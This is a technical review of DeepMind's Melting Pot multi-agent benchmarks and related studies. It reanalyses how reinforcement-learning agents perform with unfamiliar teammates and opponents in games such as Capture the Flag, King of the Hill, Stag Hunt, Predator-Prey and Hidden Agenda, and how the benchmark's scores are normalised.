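In the paintball game Capture the Flag, the trained agents scored no better than random players even alongside three capable bots. If they had learned some useful part of the game, such as defending the base, these teammates should have given them a chance to use it. Agents did show a partial skill of this kind in Clean Up, where players eat apples that grow only if somebody cleans the river. Self-interested V-MPO agents scored 0.0 in self-play, presumably because nobody cleaned. When three of them joined four bots that spend their time cleaning, they averaged 280.5, against 69.1 for random players. They had learned to harvest, but could use the skill only when others cleaned.

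The focal agents may have learned nothing because of how they were rewarded in training. The bots were trained with two of the same algorithms, but they had shaped rewards to get them started and the focal agents did not. As long as neither team captures a flag, all eight focal agents get a reward of 0 whatever they do, so training has nothing to reinforce.

The exploiters' results strengthen the case by showing that A3C could learn useful play from the game's ordinary reward if someone on the field could already capture a flag. Like the ordinary A3C agents, the exploiters had no shaped rewards, but they trained with bots instead of through self-play. A lone exploiter had three teammates who already captured flags, so it saw rewards from the start and could learn which of its own actions led to more of them. A team of exploiters faced opponents who scored about 13 times a match, so it could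 at least learn to obstruct them. A3C reached −3.8 after self-play and 5.7 after training with the bots.

DeepMind had seen something similar in earlier work on the Quake version of Capture the Flag. Jaderberg and colleagues report that their baseline agent learned nothing when its only reward was for winning the match. With hand-tuned shaped rewards, it learned but levelled off below strong human players. Their best agents also had rewards for intermediate events, and adjusted the size of those rewards during training. A reward at the end of a five-minute match is even rarer than a reward per capture, but in both cases the difficulty is learning from rare rewards.

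This evidence isn't conclusive, because a team with some skill could lose 13–0 to much better opponents, just as a team with none could. Leibo and colleagues don't report matches between trained and random agents or the number of flags captured in self-play, either of which would have settled the question.

A random-level score also doesn't always mean that agents have learned nothing. In Arena Running with Scissors, a version of rock, paper, scissors for eight players, agents from all three algorithms scored between −0.02 and 0.09, close to random play at about 0. Exploiters scored 0.60 against bots that always play rock. But a player who mixes the three choices evenly scores 0 on average against any opponent. Agents that had learned this safe strategy would also have scored about 0, whereas safe play can't explain losing by 13 flags.

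The results for the A3C and OPRE agents in King of the Hill are less clear. These agents may have learned a little, since even clumsy players sometimes earn a reward in this game, and a lone A3C agent among the bots that stay near the hill did 68 points better than a random player. Their play may have worked only against the weak opponents they trained with, which would be a failure to generalise, but a lack of skill explains the scores just as well.

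### The V-MPO agents among V-MPO bots

Of the paintball agents, only those trained with V-MPO in King of the Hill had clearly learned to play, so only their scores are much use for judging how well teamwork holds up.

Their best-looking result against a strong team, the 3-point loss, is the least informative. The bots in that test had trained with V-MPO on the game's ordinary reward, just as the focal agents had. Two groups with the same kind of training should be about equally good, so a draw is the expected result even if both had learned a style of play that would fail against anybody else.

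The draw is more useful as a check on the lone-agent test with the same bots. Since the two teams were about equally strong, the V-MPO agents were probably no less skilled than the bots. Yet a lone V-MPO agent lowered its team's score by 55 points. Some of that drop could come from unfamiliarity, for example if the newcomer and a teammate both went to guard the same entrance. This is the closest the paintball results come to isolating the effect of unfamiliar teammates, and the effect is small, at 9% of the drop caused by a random player. In the card game Hanabi, by comparison, agents lost about nine tenths of their score when they switched to partners from other training runs.

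The test with spawn campers, by contrast, shows no sign of an extra penalty for unfamiliar teammates. V-MPO's team lost that match by 156 points, or 39 per agent. A lone V-MPO agent that joined three spawn campers also lowered its team's result by 39 points. This would be expected if the agents were slightly weaker than the bots and their teammates made no difference. The comparison is crude, because the damage from several weak players doesn't simply add up.

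The raw scores suggest that differences of this size can arise between players with no difference in skill. Leibo and colleagues write that they trained no prosocial variants, which learn from the average reward of all players, on zero-sum games, where that average is always 0. Their table nevertheless has scores for prosocial A3C agents in both paintball games. If these agents did train on a constant reward of 0, they should play no better than random players, and on the whole they don't. As teams in King of the Hill, they scored −990 each time. Alone with the bots, they scored −601, −85 and −708, where random players scored −604, −145 and −652. Two sets of players with nothing to guide them thus differed by as much as 60 points, so a 55-point loss in one test is weak evidence.

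The A3C bots were less familiar to V-MPO's agents because they were trained with a different algorithm and reward. The agents won easily, both as a team of four (628) and when one agent played with three of the bots (402). The single agent achieved almost two thirds of the margin that four did. The score doesn't show whether it adapted well to unfamiliar teammates or shot and painted so much better than the other seven players that it hardly needed them.

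### Prosocial agents in the Stag Hunt

Stag Hunt in the Matrix is a clearer case than paintball of agents that do well in training and badly with strangers. Eight players collect tokens for "stag" or "hare" and then challenge one another with a beam. If both players in an encounter have chosen stag, they get 4 points each. A player who has chosen hare always gets 2, and a player who has chosen stag gets nothing against one who has chosen hare.

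If a share $s$ of the other players hunt stag, a stag hunter expects $4s$ points per encounter and a hare hunter expects 2. Hunting stag earns more on average only if $s$ is more than one half, so a player needs some confidence that the others will hunt stag too.

Leibo and colleagues trained ordinary agents on their own reward and prosocial variants on the group's average. These are the results for OPRE:

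| Test | OPRE | Prosocial OPRE | Exploiter | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 29.5 | 41.6 | – | 1.2 |
| One agent with seven stag hunters | 34.1 | 16.4 | 65.9 | 2.7 |
| One agent with seven hare hunters | 26.4 | 2.4 | 54.4 | 1.3 |
| Two agents with six bots that hunt stag until a partner hunts hare | 40.4 | 27.7 | 53.8 | 4.0 |

Prosocial training raised the self-play score by 41% but lowered the score in all three tests with strangers. Unlike the Capture the Flag agents, these agents had clearly learned something in training, but much of it did not help them with strangers. The prosocial versions of A3C and V-MPO also did worse in all three tests with strangers, although they had no advantage in self-play.

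Leibo and colleagues explain the drop as overfitting. The prosocial agents trained only with cooperative partners, so they learned only to cooperate, and strangers who don't cooperate can exploit them. This explanation fits the test with hare hunters very well. An agent that keeps hunting stag there gets nothing from each encounter, and prosocial OPRE scored 2.4, barely above random play.

Exploitation by other players doesn't fit the result in the test with stag hunters, where prosocial OPRE scored less than half as much as ordinary OPRE. All seven bots in that test were trained to hunt stag, so none of them would exploit a cooperative newcomer, and hunting stag is the right choice.

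The rule for ties may be part of the reason. After an encounter, the player with the lower payoff leaves the game for 200 of the 1,000 steps. If the payoffs are equal, as they are between two stag hunters, the player who fired the beam stays and the other leaves. This gives a self-interested agent good reason to fire first, but a prosocial agent much less, because the group gains the same 8 points and one player has to leave whoever fires. Among strangers who fire first, a prosocial agent would be removed repeatedly and have about four encounters in an episode, earning about 16 points at 4 points each. The prosocial versions of OPRE, V-MPO and A3C scored 16.4, 18.1 and 20.9.

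This is only a guess, since Leibo and colleagues don't report how often the agents fired. But results from the Prisoner's Dilemma, which has the same encounter rules but different payoffs, also suggest that prosocial agents had too few encounters. A player who meets a cooperator in that game gets 3 points for cooperating and 4 for defecting. Among seven cooperative bots, ordinary OPRE scored 28.2 and prosocial OPRE 5.5. Even if the ordinary agent always defected and the prosocial one always cooperated, the difference in payoff would account for only a quarter of the ordinary agent's score. The rest of the gap must come from the number of encounters, which was at least seven for the ordinary agent and about two for the prosocial one. Some of that difference is a direct result of cooperating, because a defector who meets a cooperator always stays in the game.

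If the guess is right, the prosocial agents were overfitted in a second way. Besides trusting everyone, they had never needed to be quick, because it made little difference to them in training which of two partners stayed in the game. The Stag Hunt result is also based on only one training run per algorithm. In the 2022 tests, which used three runs, Agapiou and colleagues found that prosocial agents performed best in this game.

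In 2021, prosocial training raised scores in Clean Up, though it hurt elsewhere. In self-play, the self-interested versions of A3C, OPRE and V-MPO all scored 0.0, while the prosocial versions scored 36.9, 72.8 and 188.6. The prosocial agents had a smaller advantage when three bots that never clean joined four focal agents. They scored 3.5, 18.7 and 28.4, and the self-interested agents again scored 0.0. Leibo and colleagues conclude that an agent that does well across the whole suite will have to be selfish in some situations and prosocial in others.

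## The 2022 revision: fewer paintball tests, new team games

DeepMind released Melting Pot 2.0 in November 2022, with more than twice as many substrates as the 2021 version and more than three times as many scenarios. Google DeepMind lists over 50 substrates and over 256 scenarios. According to the release notes in Ecosyste.ms' *Recent Releases of dm-meltingpot*, version 2.0.0 replaced all the original substrates, bots and scenarios, so the 2022 scores aren't directly comparable with the 2021 scores, even for games that kept their names.

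The number of paintball scenarios fell from ten to six, and their share of the suite fell from about 12% to about 2%. But DeepMind added other games with opposing sides: Predator-Prey, which has 22 scenarios, and Hidden Agenda, which was added in version 2.1.0 and has three. In both games, the sides differ in size and in what their players can do.

### Roles for unequal sides

The 2021 version fully supported only games in which all players had the same possible observations and actions. Agapiou and colleagues removed this restriction by giving each player slot a role, such as predator or prey, which determines what the player in that slot can observe and do.

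Roles also change how a test picks its focal players. A group of agents used to be a single pool of policies, $f$. It now has a pool for each role, and the policy for slot $i$ comes from the pool for that slot's role, $r_i$:

$$\pi_i \sim f(\,\cdot \mid r_i).$$

A group can therefore train some agents only as predators and others only as prey without losing points. Specialisation within a role is still risky. If only one of the group's predators has learned to guard the eastern exit, a test that draws five predators separately may leave it out or draw it twice.

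Players with different roles can benefit each other. In the trading game Fruit Market, apple farmers harvest apples more easily but get more reward for eating bananas. The reverse is true for banana farmers, so both do best by trading.

### The six paintball scenarios

The paintball rules are essentially those of 2021, and the bots for Capture the Flag again had shaped rewards in training. These are the scenarios, with DeepMind's numbering:

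| Game | Scenario | Focal players | Bots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capture the Flag | 0 | Team of four | Trained with shaped rewards |
| Capture the Flag | 1 | One, with three bots | Trained with shaped rewards |
| King of the Hill | 0 | Team of four | Trained on the ordinary reward |
| King of the Hill | 1 | Team of four | Spawn campers |
| King of the Hill | 2 | One, with three bots | Trained on the ordinary reward |
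| King of the Hill | 3 | One, with three bots | Spawn campers |

Half the scenarios still test a familiar team against unfamiliar opponents, and half test ad hoc teamwork. But the unfamiliar players now come from fewer populations of bots. Capture the Flag had two populations in 2021 and now has one, so a team could do well by finding a weakness in that population. King of the Hill went from three to two and no longer has a counterpart to the A3C bots that V-MPO's team had beaten by 628 points.

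The early public software also had a mistake in the settings that mark which players are focal when one team plays another. Ecosyste.ms lists a correction in version 1.0.3. If those settings mix players from both teams, the players' gains and losses partly cancel and the score moves toward zero. The scores in the 2021 paper don't look affected, because a team of random players could hardly have averaged −990 in King of the Hill if the average had included some of the winners.

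### Predator-Prey: allies with separate rewards

In paintball, teammates always get the same reward. In Predator-Prey, players on the same side need one another but also compete for food.

Prey eat apples, which are worth 1 point, and acorns, which are worth 18. Eating an acorn takes a long time, and the player can't move until it finishes. Predators earn reward by eating prey. They can also eat other predators, which earns them nothing but removes a competitor. An eaten player returns after 200 steps.

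Predators have a higher top speed than prey but tire sooner. A coloured bar above each player shows everyone its remaining stamina. On most maps, prey can retreat into tall grass that predators can't enter, although a predator can still reach one square over the edge.

Prey can also protect one another by staying close. When a predator attacks, the game counts the predators and prey within a radius of 3, leaving out any prey that are eating acorns. If the prey outnumber the predators, the attack fails. For example, a lone predator can't eat any of three prey that are moving together, but it can eat one if the other two stop to eat acorns or if two more predators arrive.

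Prey are safest if they all stay together and none of them stops to eat in the open. But a player who leaves the group is more likely to reach food first, and one who stops to eat an acorn gets all 18 points while the others lose some of their protection. Unlike paintball players, prey therefore face a social dilemma within their own team.

Predator-Prey has four maps. Alley Hunt is a maze with dead ends, and Open is a large field of apples and acorns. Orchard has an apple-rich area to the north and an acorn-rich area to the east. Random Forest has only acorns, and its patches of grass are too small to be safe. The table shows which scenarios fill a whole side with focal agents and which put one focal agent on a side with bots.

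| Map | Predators and prey | Whole side of focal agents | One focal agent among bots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alley Hunt | 5 and 8 | Prey: 0; predators: 1 | Predator: 2; prey: 3 |
| Open | 3 and 10 | Prey: 0; predators: 1, 4 | Predator: 2, 5; prey: 3, 6 |
| Orchard | 5 and 8 | Prey: 0; predators: 1, 4 | Predator: 2, 5; prey: 3, 6 |
| Random Forest | 5 and 8 | Prey: 0; predators: 1 | Predator: 2; prey: 3 |

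Ten scenarios thus test teammates who trained together, and twelve test ad hoc teamwork. DeepMind doesn't label scenarios by this distinction. It labels a scenario with five focal predators and eight background prey "visitor" because the bots outnumber the focal agents, even though the five predators trained together.

Orchard has perhaps the best tests of whether familiar teammates can adapt to their opponents. In scenario 1, most prey go for apples, so Agapiou and colleagues recommend that most predators guard the route north and at least one watch the acorns. In scenario 4, most prey go for acorns, so most predators should guard those instead. Five predators that learned one fixed arrangement in training would do well in one scenario and poorly in the other.

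When one predator joins four unfamiliar partners on the same map, it has to cover whichever area they have left open, as in the slower version of the two-lane game.

Some of the other ad hoc scenarios need little teamwork. In Open, prey can carry acorns back to the tall grass and eat them safely there. Agapiou and colleagues call this strategy "relatively individualistic" and say it doesn't take much coordination. An agent that learned it in training could score well with unfamiliar teammates even if it ignored them.

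Separate rewards also change what the score measures. A lone paintball agent's score reflects how its whole team did, but a lone predator's score counts only the prey it catches itself. If it drives prey toward other predators, they get the points. If it eats another predator, it loses nothing and may catch more prey. The bots' rewards don't enter the focal per-capita return, so a lone predator could get a high score while making its side worse off.

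### Hidden Agenda: teammates who don't know who is on their team

*Hidden Agenda* (Kopparapu, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues, 2022) introduced the game ten months before Melting Pot 2.0. It resembles the video game *Among Us*. Four crewmates try to refuel their ship while one impostor tries to stop them. The impostor knows everyone's role, but the crewmates know only their own.

Crewmates collect fuel, carrying at most two units at a time, and win if they deposit 32 units in the middle of the map. The impostor can freeze a crewmate for the rest of the game with a short-range beam, and wins when only one crewmate is still active. If neither side has won after 3,000 steps, the game is a draw.

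Every 200 steps, or as soon as an unfrozen crewmate sees the impostor fire, the game moves all active players to a voting room. They have 25 steps to vote for a player or abstain, and they can see each other's votes and change their own. Players can communicate only through these votes. A player with a majority at the end is out of the game. If that player is the impostor, the crewmates win immediately. Otherwise, they lose a crewmate.

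Melting Pot 2.0 has three Hidden Agenda scenarios:

- In scenario 0, four focal crewmates face a background impostor that freezes players at the first opportunity and takes little care to avoid witnesses. This tests a familiar side.
- In scenario 1, one focal impostor faces four background crewmates. They run away if it chases them but aren't very good at identifying it. The impostor has no teammates, so this isn't a test of teamwork.
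- In scenario 2, two focal crewmates join two background crewmates against a background impostor. This tests ad hoc teamwork, although each focal crewmate has one partner from its own training group.

Scenario 2 looks harder than the other two. The game assigns colours at random in each episode, so a focal crewmate can't tell by colour which of the other four players is its old partner. While all five players are active, a majority takes three votes, so even if the two focal crewmates identify each other and the impostor, they need at least one bot's vote.

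Crewmates that trained together might also develop private conventions about votes, as Hanabi agents do about hints. Kopparapu and colleagues found behavior that could lead to such conventions in one set of trained agents, where the four crewmates formed two pairs. The members of each pair stayed close together while collecting fuel and tended to vote the same way. The researchers didn't test whether such pairs could work with strangers.

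Training outcomes also varied between runs in these experiments. Kopparapu and colleagues trained five agents together, one always as the impostor and four always as crewmates, and repeated this ten times with different random seeds. During training, they gave the part of the network that predicts rewards the impostor's identity as input, and they also trained each agent to guess the other players' roles. In five runs the impostor ended up winning most games by freezing crewmates, in three the crewmates usually won by voting, and in two they usually won by refuelling. With ordinary A3C agents, which had neither aid, the impostor ended up winning most games in all ten runs.

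Kopparapu and colleagues think the losing side stopped improving because it lost too quickly to learn a counter-strategy. If so, some runs would have produced crewmates that never learned to handle a competent impostor, and others impostors that never learned to beat a competent crew. Both would be poorly prepared for unfamiliar players, even though every run used the same training program.

Average rewards in self-play are slightly more informative in this game than in paintball. Kopparapu and colleagues gave each player 4 points for a win and −4 for a loss, apart from some small shaped rewards. When the crewmates win, the average across all five players is

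$$\frac{4 \times 4 - 4}{5} = 2.4,$$

and when the impostor wins, it is −2.4. The average therefore shows which side wins more often, though still not how well either side plays. If both sides improve equally, it stays the same.

A crewmate's score in scenario 2 also has no convenient reference point like paintball's 0, because the two sides aren't symmetrical. To find out whether the two focal crewmates help, researchers would have to replace them with two more background crewmates and measure how that team does against the same impostor.

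### What the 2022 tests found

Agapiou and colleagues tested the same three learning methods as the 2021 paper, but trained each three times per game instead of once. They renamed the A3C agent ACB because it had come to differ from the original algorithm. They tuned the methods' settings on a limited set of games, without using test scores. They describe the results as a rough indication of what off-the-shelf methods can do, and encourage other researchers to run their own tests.

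Agents again scored close to random in Capture the Flag. Agapiou and colleagues list it with Collaborative Cooking and Running with Scissors as games in which the methods "failed to generalize at all". Bad luck is an unlikely explanation after three more training runs. All the methods now had PopArt, the layer that keeps reward predictions on a steady scale, so the result can't be due to its absence either.

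The 2021 results suggested that the Capture the Flag agents had learned almost nothing, so "failed to generalize" still seems the wrong description. It implies that they had learned something useful that didn't carry over to unfamiliar players. Agapiou and colleagues recommend shaped rewards to get self-play training started, and Melting Pot's rules allow them for focal agents too. Training a focal population with shaped rewards would be a simple way to test whether its teamwork generalizes.

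Collaborative Cooking is a more direct example of trouble with unfamiliar teammates. In one of its scenarios, random agents did better than all the trained agents. The bots there were competent cooks, and Agapiou and colleagues explain that the random agents stayed out of their way while the trained ones interfered.

Some games had near-random scores across the board, but King of the Hill, Predator-Prey and Hidden Agenda did not. In most games outside the near-random group, agents scored above random but had plenty of room to improve.

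The overall ranking of the methods also changed:

| | 2021 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| First | V-MPO | ACB (formerly A3C) |
| Second | OPRE | V-MPO |
| Third | A3C | OPRE |

A3C's rise from last place to first is a reason not to read much into the 2021 comparison. Agapiou and colleagues attribute the rise mainly to PopArt. This is plausible, but the scenarios, the hardware and the methods' settings also changed. OPRE gained the same layer and still fell to last. Agapiou and colleagues suggest that PopArt may have helped OPRE less, the new scenarios may be harder for it, or the new hardware may have affected it differently. They also used a crude way of combining what its many co-players see, which probably limited it in large games. Training ACB with and without PopArt on the same games would show how much PopArt contributed to its rise.

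The number of training runs is also still small for games like Hidden Agenda. Suppose a method's runs end in one of three ways with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the proportions seen in the ten runs with extra help. Three runs would include all three outcomes only 18% of the time ($6 \times 0.5 \times 0.3 \times 0.2$), and all three would end the same way another 16% of the time. Two methods could therefore have different average scores just because their runs happened to reach different outcomes.

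### When the exploiter fails

Agapiou and colleagues again trained an exploiter on each scenario. These exploiters did no better than random in King of the Hill scenarios 0, 1 and 3, or in scenarios from several other games, including the Random Forest scenario with one focal prey.

The new exploiters had PopArt and mostly still failed, which supports the 2021 paper's explanation of similar failures, that the bots were too strong for a beginner to learn from. The losing sides in Hidden Agenda seem to have had the same problem. In King of the Hill, the exploiter beat random play only in scenario 2, where it had three capable teammates and no spawn campers (opponents who shoot players as they enter the game). Scenario 3 also provided capable teammates, but its spawn campers may leave a beginner little chance to try anything.

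A failed exploiter also distorts the performance score, because whichever agent did best gets a 1, the top of the scale. A score of 1 means roughly "as good as an agent that trained on the test" only if the exploiter is strong. If it fails, the best ordinary agent gets a 1 even if it played badly.

The invented numbers below illustrate the effect in a King of the Hill scenario. Methods A and B play equally badly in both cases, and only the exploiter's return changes.

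| Agent | Return | Score if the exploiter gets −990 | Score if the exploiter gets 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | −990 | 0 | 0 |
| Method A | −970 | 0.18 | 0.02 |
| Method B | −880 | 1 | 0.09 |

If one team or the other always holds the hill, a return of −880 means that Method B's team held it for 60 frames out of 1,000. It lost overwhelmingly, yet with a failed exploiter it gets a perfect score. The calculation is

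$$\frac{-880-(-990)}{-880-(-990)} = 1.$$

With an exploiter that reaches 200, the denominator is 1,190 instead of 110, and the score falls to 0.09.

The order of the two methods is the same in both columns, but this isn't true once researchers average over several scenarios. Suppose that in a second scenario random play gets −4, the exploiter gets 6, Method A gets 2 and Method B gets −2. Method A then scores 0.6 and Method B scores 0.2. Averaged over both scenarios, the results are:

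| | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|
| Exploiter fails in King of the Hill | 0.39 | 0.60 |
| Exploiter succeeds in King of the Hill | 0.31 | 0.15 |

When the exploiter fails, Method B scores higher overall because it lost one hopeless match by slightly less. The difference between holding the hill for 60 frames and holding it for 15 outweighs Method A's much better result in the second scenario.

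Agapiou and colleagues acknowledge that failed exploiters make the scores of the other agents look "artificially high". In King of the Hill, three of the four scores in the game's average have this problem, so a high average doesn't show that agents could hold the hill against strangers. The raw returns are a much better guide.

A very low score at the bottom of the scale can also make the other scores misleading. In Coins, a two-player game about cooperation, random agents did so much worse than all the others that every trained agent got a high score. But when Agapiou and colleagues watched the trained agents play, they found that none had learned to cooperate.

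A better exploiter can sometimes solve the problem. In the two-player version of Running with Scissors, the ACB exploiter was no better than random in five scenarios. Agapiou and colleagues therefore trained an OPRE exploiter, which did very well. In paintball, researchers could also use the bots' own level, a return of 0, as the reference point.

Later work has kept the 2022 scale. AIcrowd's *Evaluation Score Update*, a notice to participants in a 2023 contest based on Melting Pot, describes a switch to it from a slightly different scale, which set random play at 0 and the exploiter at 1. The new scale sets the lowest score among DeepMind's agents at 0 and the highest at 1. In a King of the Hill scenario where the exploiter does no better than random play, the old scale would divide by almost zero. AIcrowd noted that the two scales agree for most scenarios and didn't expect the switch to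 have much effect on the contest's rankings. But as the example with Methods A and B shows, rescaling one scenario can be enough to change which method has the higher average.

*Beyond the high score* (2025), a reanalysis of the contest's results, uses the same range and explains that new agents can score above 1 if they beat DeepMind's best agent, or below 0 if they do worse than its worst. On the invented scale with the failed exploiter, a new team with a return of −700 would score 2.6, even though it would have lost the hill for 850 frames out of 1,000.

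## Training with more varied co-players, 2021 to 2024

If agents adapt too narrowly to the few partners they practise with, more varied practice should help. Two DeepMind studies tried this in versions of Capture the Flag with two players on each side. One changed how many agents trained together and, separately, how many maps they trained on. The other trained a series of policies, each against a mixture of the earlier ones. Both produced stronger teams, but neither tested them against players made by a different method.

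### When variety pays

In the slower version of the two-lane game, a player can wait and see which lane its partner takes. Suppose that waiting costs 0.1 points. A player that waits scores 0.9 with any partner who commits early. A player that always goes left scores 1 with partners who go right and 0 with partners who go left. If a share $u$ of its training partners go left, it averages $1-u$, so waiting is the better policy only if

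$$0.9 > 1-u, \quad\text{that is, if}\quad u > 0.1.$$

In self-play, $u$ falls to 0 and waiting never helps. Varied partners can make the adaptable policy worth learning, but only if enough of them differ in a way that matters and continue to do so.

That is hard to achieve when the partners are learning too. Sixteen agents that practise this game together all score more if they settle on the same arrangement, so training pushes $u$ back toward 0, and even a large group may contain very little useful variety. Another group of sixteen may settle on the opposite arrangement, and the two groups would then fail with each other just as two self-play pairs do.

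### Populations of 1 to 16 agents

DeepMind trained its Quake agents in a group of 30, which it said would provide diverse teammates and opponents. The maps also changed from match to match, so the results couldn't show how much each kind of variety contributed. *Quantifying the effects of environment and population diversity in multi-agent reinforcement learning* (McKee, Leibo and colleagues, 2022, first posted in 2021) varied the two separately in four games.

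One of these was a two-against-two game of Capture the Flag, played on a grid without paint. Walls divide the map into rooms and corridors, and a player who takes three hits leaves the game for 20 steps. Each player sees an 11-by-11 window and also knows whether the other side is holding either flag. A match lasts 2,400 steps.

Unlike DeepMind's Melting Pot baselines, the agents had shaped rewards. A player got 6 points for capturing the flag and 5 if its teammate captured it. Tagging an opponent was worth 2 points if the opponent had the flag and 1 otherwise, and picking up or returning a flag was worth 1. Nobody lost points when the other team scored, so self-play rewards don't cancel out as they do in paintball. They can therefore show whether the agents learned to play at all, but not how well the agents defend, because two teams that attack freely and neglect their own flags will both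 get high rewards.

To find out whether larger groups were really more varied, McKee and colleagues introduced a measure called expected action variation. They collected situations from simulated matches, had each agent choose an action many times in each situation, and compared the results for every pair of agents in a group. Scaled to run from 0 to 1, the measure is

$$\text{average over pairs } i \neq j \text{ and situations } s \text{ of}\quad \tfrac12\sum_a \big|\pi_i(a\mid s)-\pi_j(a\mid s)\big|,$$

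where $\pi_i(a\mid s)$ is the probability that agent $i$ takes action $a$ in situation $s$. If one agent turns left 70% of the time and right 30%, and another turns left 40% and right 60%, the distance between them is $\tfrac12(0.3+0.3)=0.3$.

McKee and colleagues describe this as, intuitively, the probability that two randomly chosen agents will act differently in the same situation. This is only approximate. Two agents that both choose between left and right by tossing a fair coin will act differently half the time, but the distance between them is 0 because they have the same policy.

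They trained groups of 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 agents on a single map, with five runs for each size. Every group then played 100 matches against every other, with two agents drawn at random from each group. They summarised the results as Elo ratings, the system used in chess. If group A has the rating $r_A$ and group B has $r_B$, the system predicts that A's average result will be

$$E_A=\frac{1}{1+10^{(r_B-r_A)/400}},$$

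counting a win as 1, a draw as one half and a loss as 0. All groups started at 1,000. After each match, the winner's rating rose and the loser's fell by the same amount, which was larger if the result was a surprise. The researchers went through the match results repeatedly until the ratings settled. A lead of 200 points corresponds to an expected result of 76%, and a lead of 400 to 91%.

The last column of this table applies the formula to the published ratings:

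| Agents in group | Expected action variation | Elo rating | Expected result against a group of one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00 | 751 | 50% |
| 2 | 0.19 | 936 | 74% |
| 4 | 0.34 | 1042 | 84% |
| 8 | 0.44 | 1123 | 89% |
| 16 | 0.48 | 1145 | 91% |

Capture the Flag is one of the games in which training with more varied co-players helped. Nearly half of the improvement came from adding a second agent. Going from 8 agents to 16 added only 22 points, which corresponds to an expected result of 53% and could easily be chance.

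Part of this levelling off follows from how training chose teammates. Each slot was filled by a separate draw from the group, so in a group of $N$, an agent's teammate was a copy of itself with probability $1/N$. That probability is 1 in a group of one, $1/2$ in a group of two, and $1/8$ in a group of eight, and doubling the group again lowers it only to $1/16$.

### Where more partners helped and where they didn't

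The other three games had mixed results. In a version of *Overcooked*, the soup-making game, McKee and colleagues paired a cook from one group with a cook from another. The average reward rose from 199.5 for agents trained alone to 302.9 for agents from groups of eight. In HarvestPatch, an apple-gathering game, it fell from 191.6 to 184.2, and in Traffic Navigation, where players must reach their goals without colliding, it rose from 56.8 to 58.8. Neither of the last two changes was statistically significant.

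The amount of variation doesn't explain which games benefited. Groups of eight had an expected action variation of 0.49 in HarvestPatch, where variety made no difference, and 0.44 in Capture the Flag, where it helped. McKee and colleagues point out that different actions sometimes lead to the same outcome. For example, two agents that walk around opposite sides of a pillar increase the measured variation, although a teammate doesn't need to treat them differently. An important difference, such as which player defends the flag, might appear in only a few situations and hardly affect the average.

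*Overcooked* gives the better evidence about teamwork because the unfamiliar player is a partner. In another set of runs, agents trained alone averaged 359.7 when they cooked with copies of themselves in their training kitchen. If the two sets are comparable, such agents scored 160 points less with partners from other groups, and training in groups of eight recovered about 100 of those points. The comparison is rough because the two experiments had different numbers of runs and may have used different kitchens. But it suggests that ordinary group training can prevent much of the loss, even though agents in a group can settle on shared habits.

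In Capture the Flag, both members of a team always came from the same group. The ratings therefore measure how well familiar teammates do against unfamiliar opponents, as do the Melting Pot scenarios with a whole focal team. McKee and colleagues ran no test like the scenarios in which a lone agent joins three strangers, so the 91% in the table doesn't show that agents from large groups would make better teammates for a stranger.

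A high rating, like V-MPO's easy wins in King of the Hill, may reflect better aim and movement rather than adaptability. Researchers could separate the two by putting a single agent from each group into the same unfamiliar team, and by testing how fast each agent moves and how well it shoots on its own.

### One map or ten thousand

For the experiment on maps, McKee and colleagues trained single agents with copies of themselves on 1, 10, 100, 1,000 or 10,000 maps. A program generated the maps by placing random rooms, joining them with maze-like corridors and then making one half a rotated copy of the other, so that neither team had an advantage. The maps were 15 to 25 squares wide and 9 to 15 high.

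The agents then played on their training maps and on 100 new ones. The reward columns below show how they did with copies of themselves. The Elo columns show how they did against agents trained on a different number of maps, first on a map they all knew and then on new maps.

| Training maps | Reward, training maps | Reward, new maps | Elo, shared training map | Elo, new maps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
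| 1 | 213.6 | 3.0 | 604 | 258 |
| 10 | 222.1 | 45.0 | 882 | 773 |
| 100 | 174.4 | 128.8 | 1245 | 1248 |
| 1,000 | 159.0 | 147.7 | 1142 | 1349 |
| 10,000 | 161.7 | 150.5 | 1124 | 1369 |

Agents that knew only one map were almost helpless on any other. With 1,000 maps, the gap between old and new had nearly closed.

Melting Pot's tests keep the map and change the players, so the results on the shared training map are more relevant here. Agents trained on 100 maps were rated 641 points higher there than agents trained only on that map, which corresponds to an expected result of 98%. Ratings on the shared map fell when agents trained on more than 100 maps, perhaps because they had too little practice on each one.

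With shaped rewards, self-play scores are clearly not a safe guide to strength. The one-map agents averaged 213.6 points in self-play, more than the agents trained on 10,000 maps, but the 10,000-map agents had an expected result of 95% against them on the familiar map. The exact difference in points isn't meaningful, because the averages come from different sets of maps and the one-map runs varied enormously.

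It isn't obvious why training on varied maps should help against new opponents. McKee and colleagues suggest that some one-map runs did badly because a beginner on a large map rarely earns a reward and has no easier maps to learn on first. A varied set includes small maps where the flags are close together. If this is the main reason, map variety taught the agents basic skills but did little to help them adapt to others. That would also fit the foraging experiment by Zhang and colleagues, where agents trained in many layouts still did worse with new partners. McKee's teams, by contrast, kept their partners, so any conventions a team had developed stayed useful.

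DeepMind took variety much further in *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (2021), which trained an agent on 700,000 games. None of these was Capture the Flag, but the paper shows the agent playing a version of it with cubes for flags. The agent brings the opponent's cube back to its own base and earns a reward before the opponent tags the agent and takes the cube back. This example tests a new game rather than unfamiliar teammates, but it shows how much an agent can carry over from sufficiently broad training.

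### Training against a mixture of earlier policies

Agents that learn together get varied co-players only by chance. Another approach is to keep old policies and deliberately train new ones against them. Rock, paper, scissors shows why this can be necessary. An agent in self-play learns to beat rock with paper, then paper with scissors, then scissors with rock, and repeats the cycle forever because training doesn't reward it for remembering how to beat opponents it no longer meets.

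Lanctot and colleagues, whose 2017 paper measured the losses in laser tag, also proposed a remedy called policy-space response oracles. Each round, the method trains a new policy against a mixture of all the earlier ones and adds it to the collection. A policy that beats only the latest opponent does badly against such a mixture. A version of this idea produced a leading StarCraft program but required training close to a thousand agents.

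Much of that training is repetition, because each new agent has to relearn how to see, move and remember, against opponents that get stronger every round. Liu, Marris and colleagues (2022) therefore stored the whole collection of policies in one neural network, a method they call neural population learning (*NeuPL*). An extra input determines which policy the network plays, and all the policies share the same layers for vision and memory.

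They tested the benefit in a two-player version of Running with Scissors, where players collect rock, paper or scissors tokens and try to work out what their opponent is collecting. New agents trained against fixed mixtures of the first two, four or seven policies from an earlier run. Some started from scratch, while others inherited the vision and memory layers from that run. Against two simple policies, both kinds learned to win, though those starting from scratch took longer. Against four or seven, the agents with inherited layers learned to win, but those starting from scratch never did, even after prolonged training.

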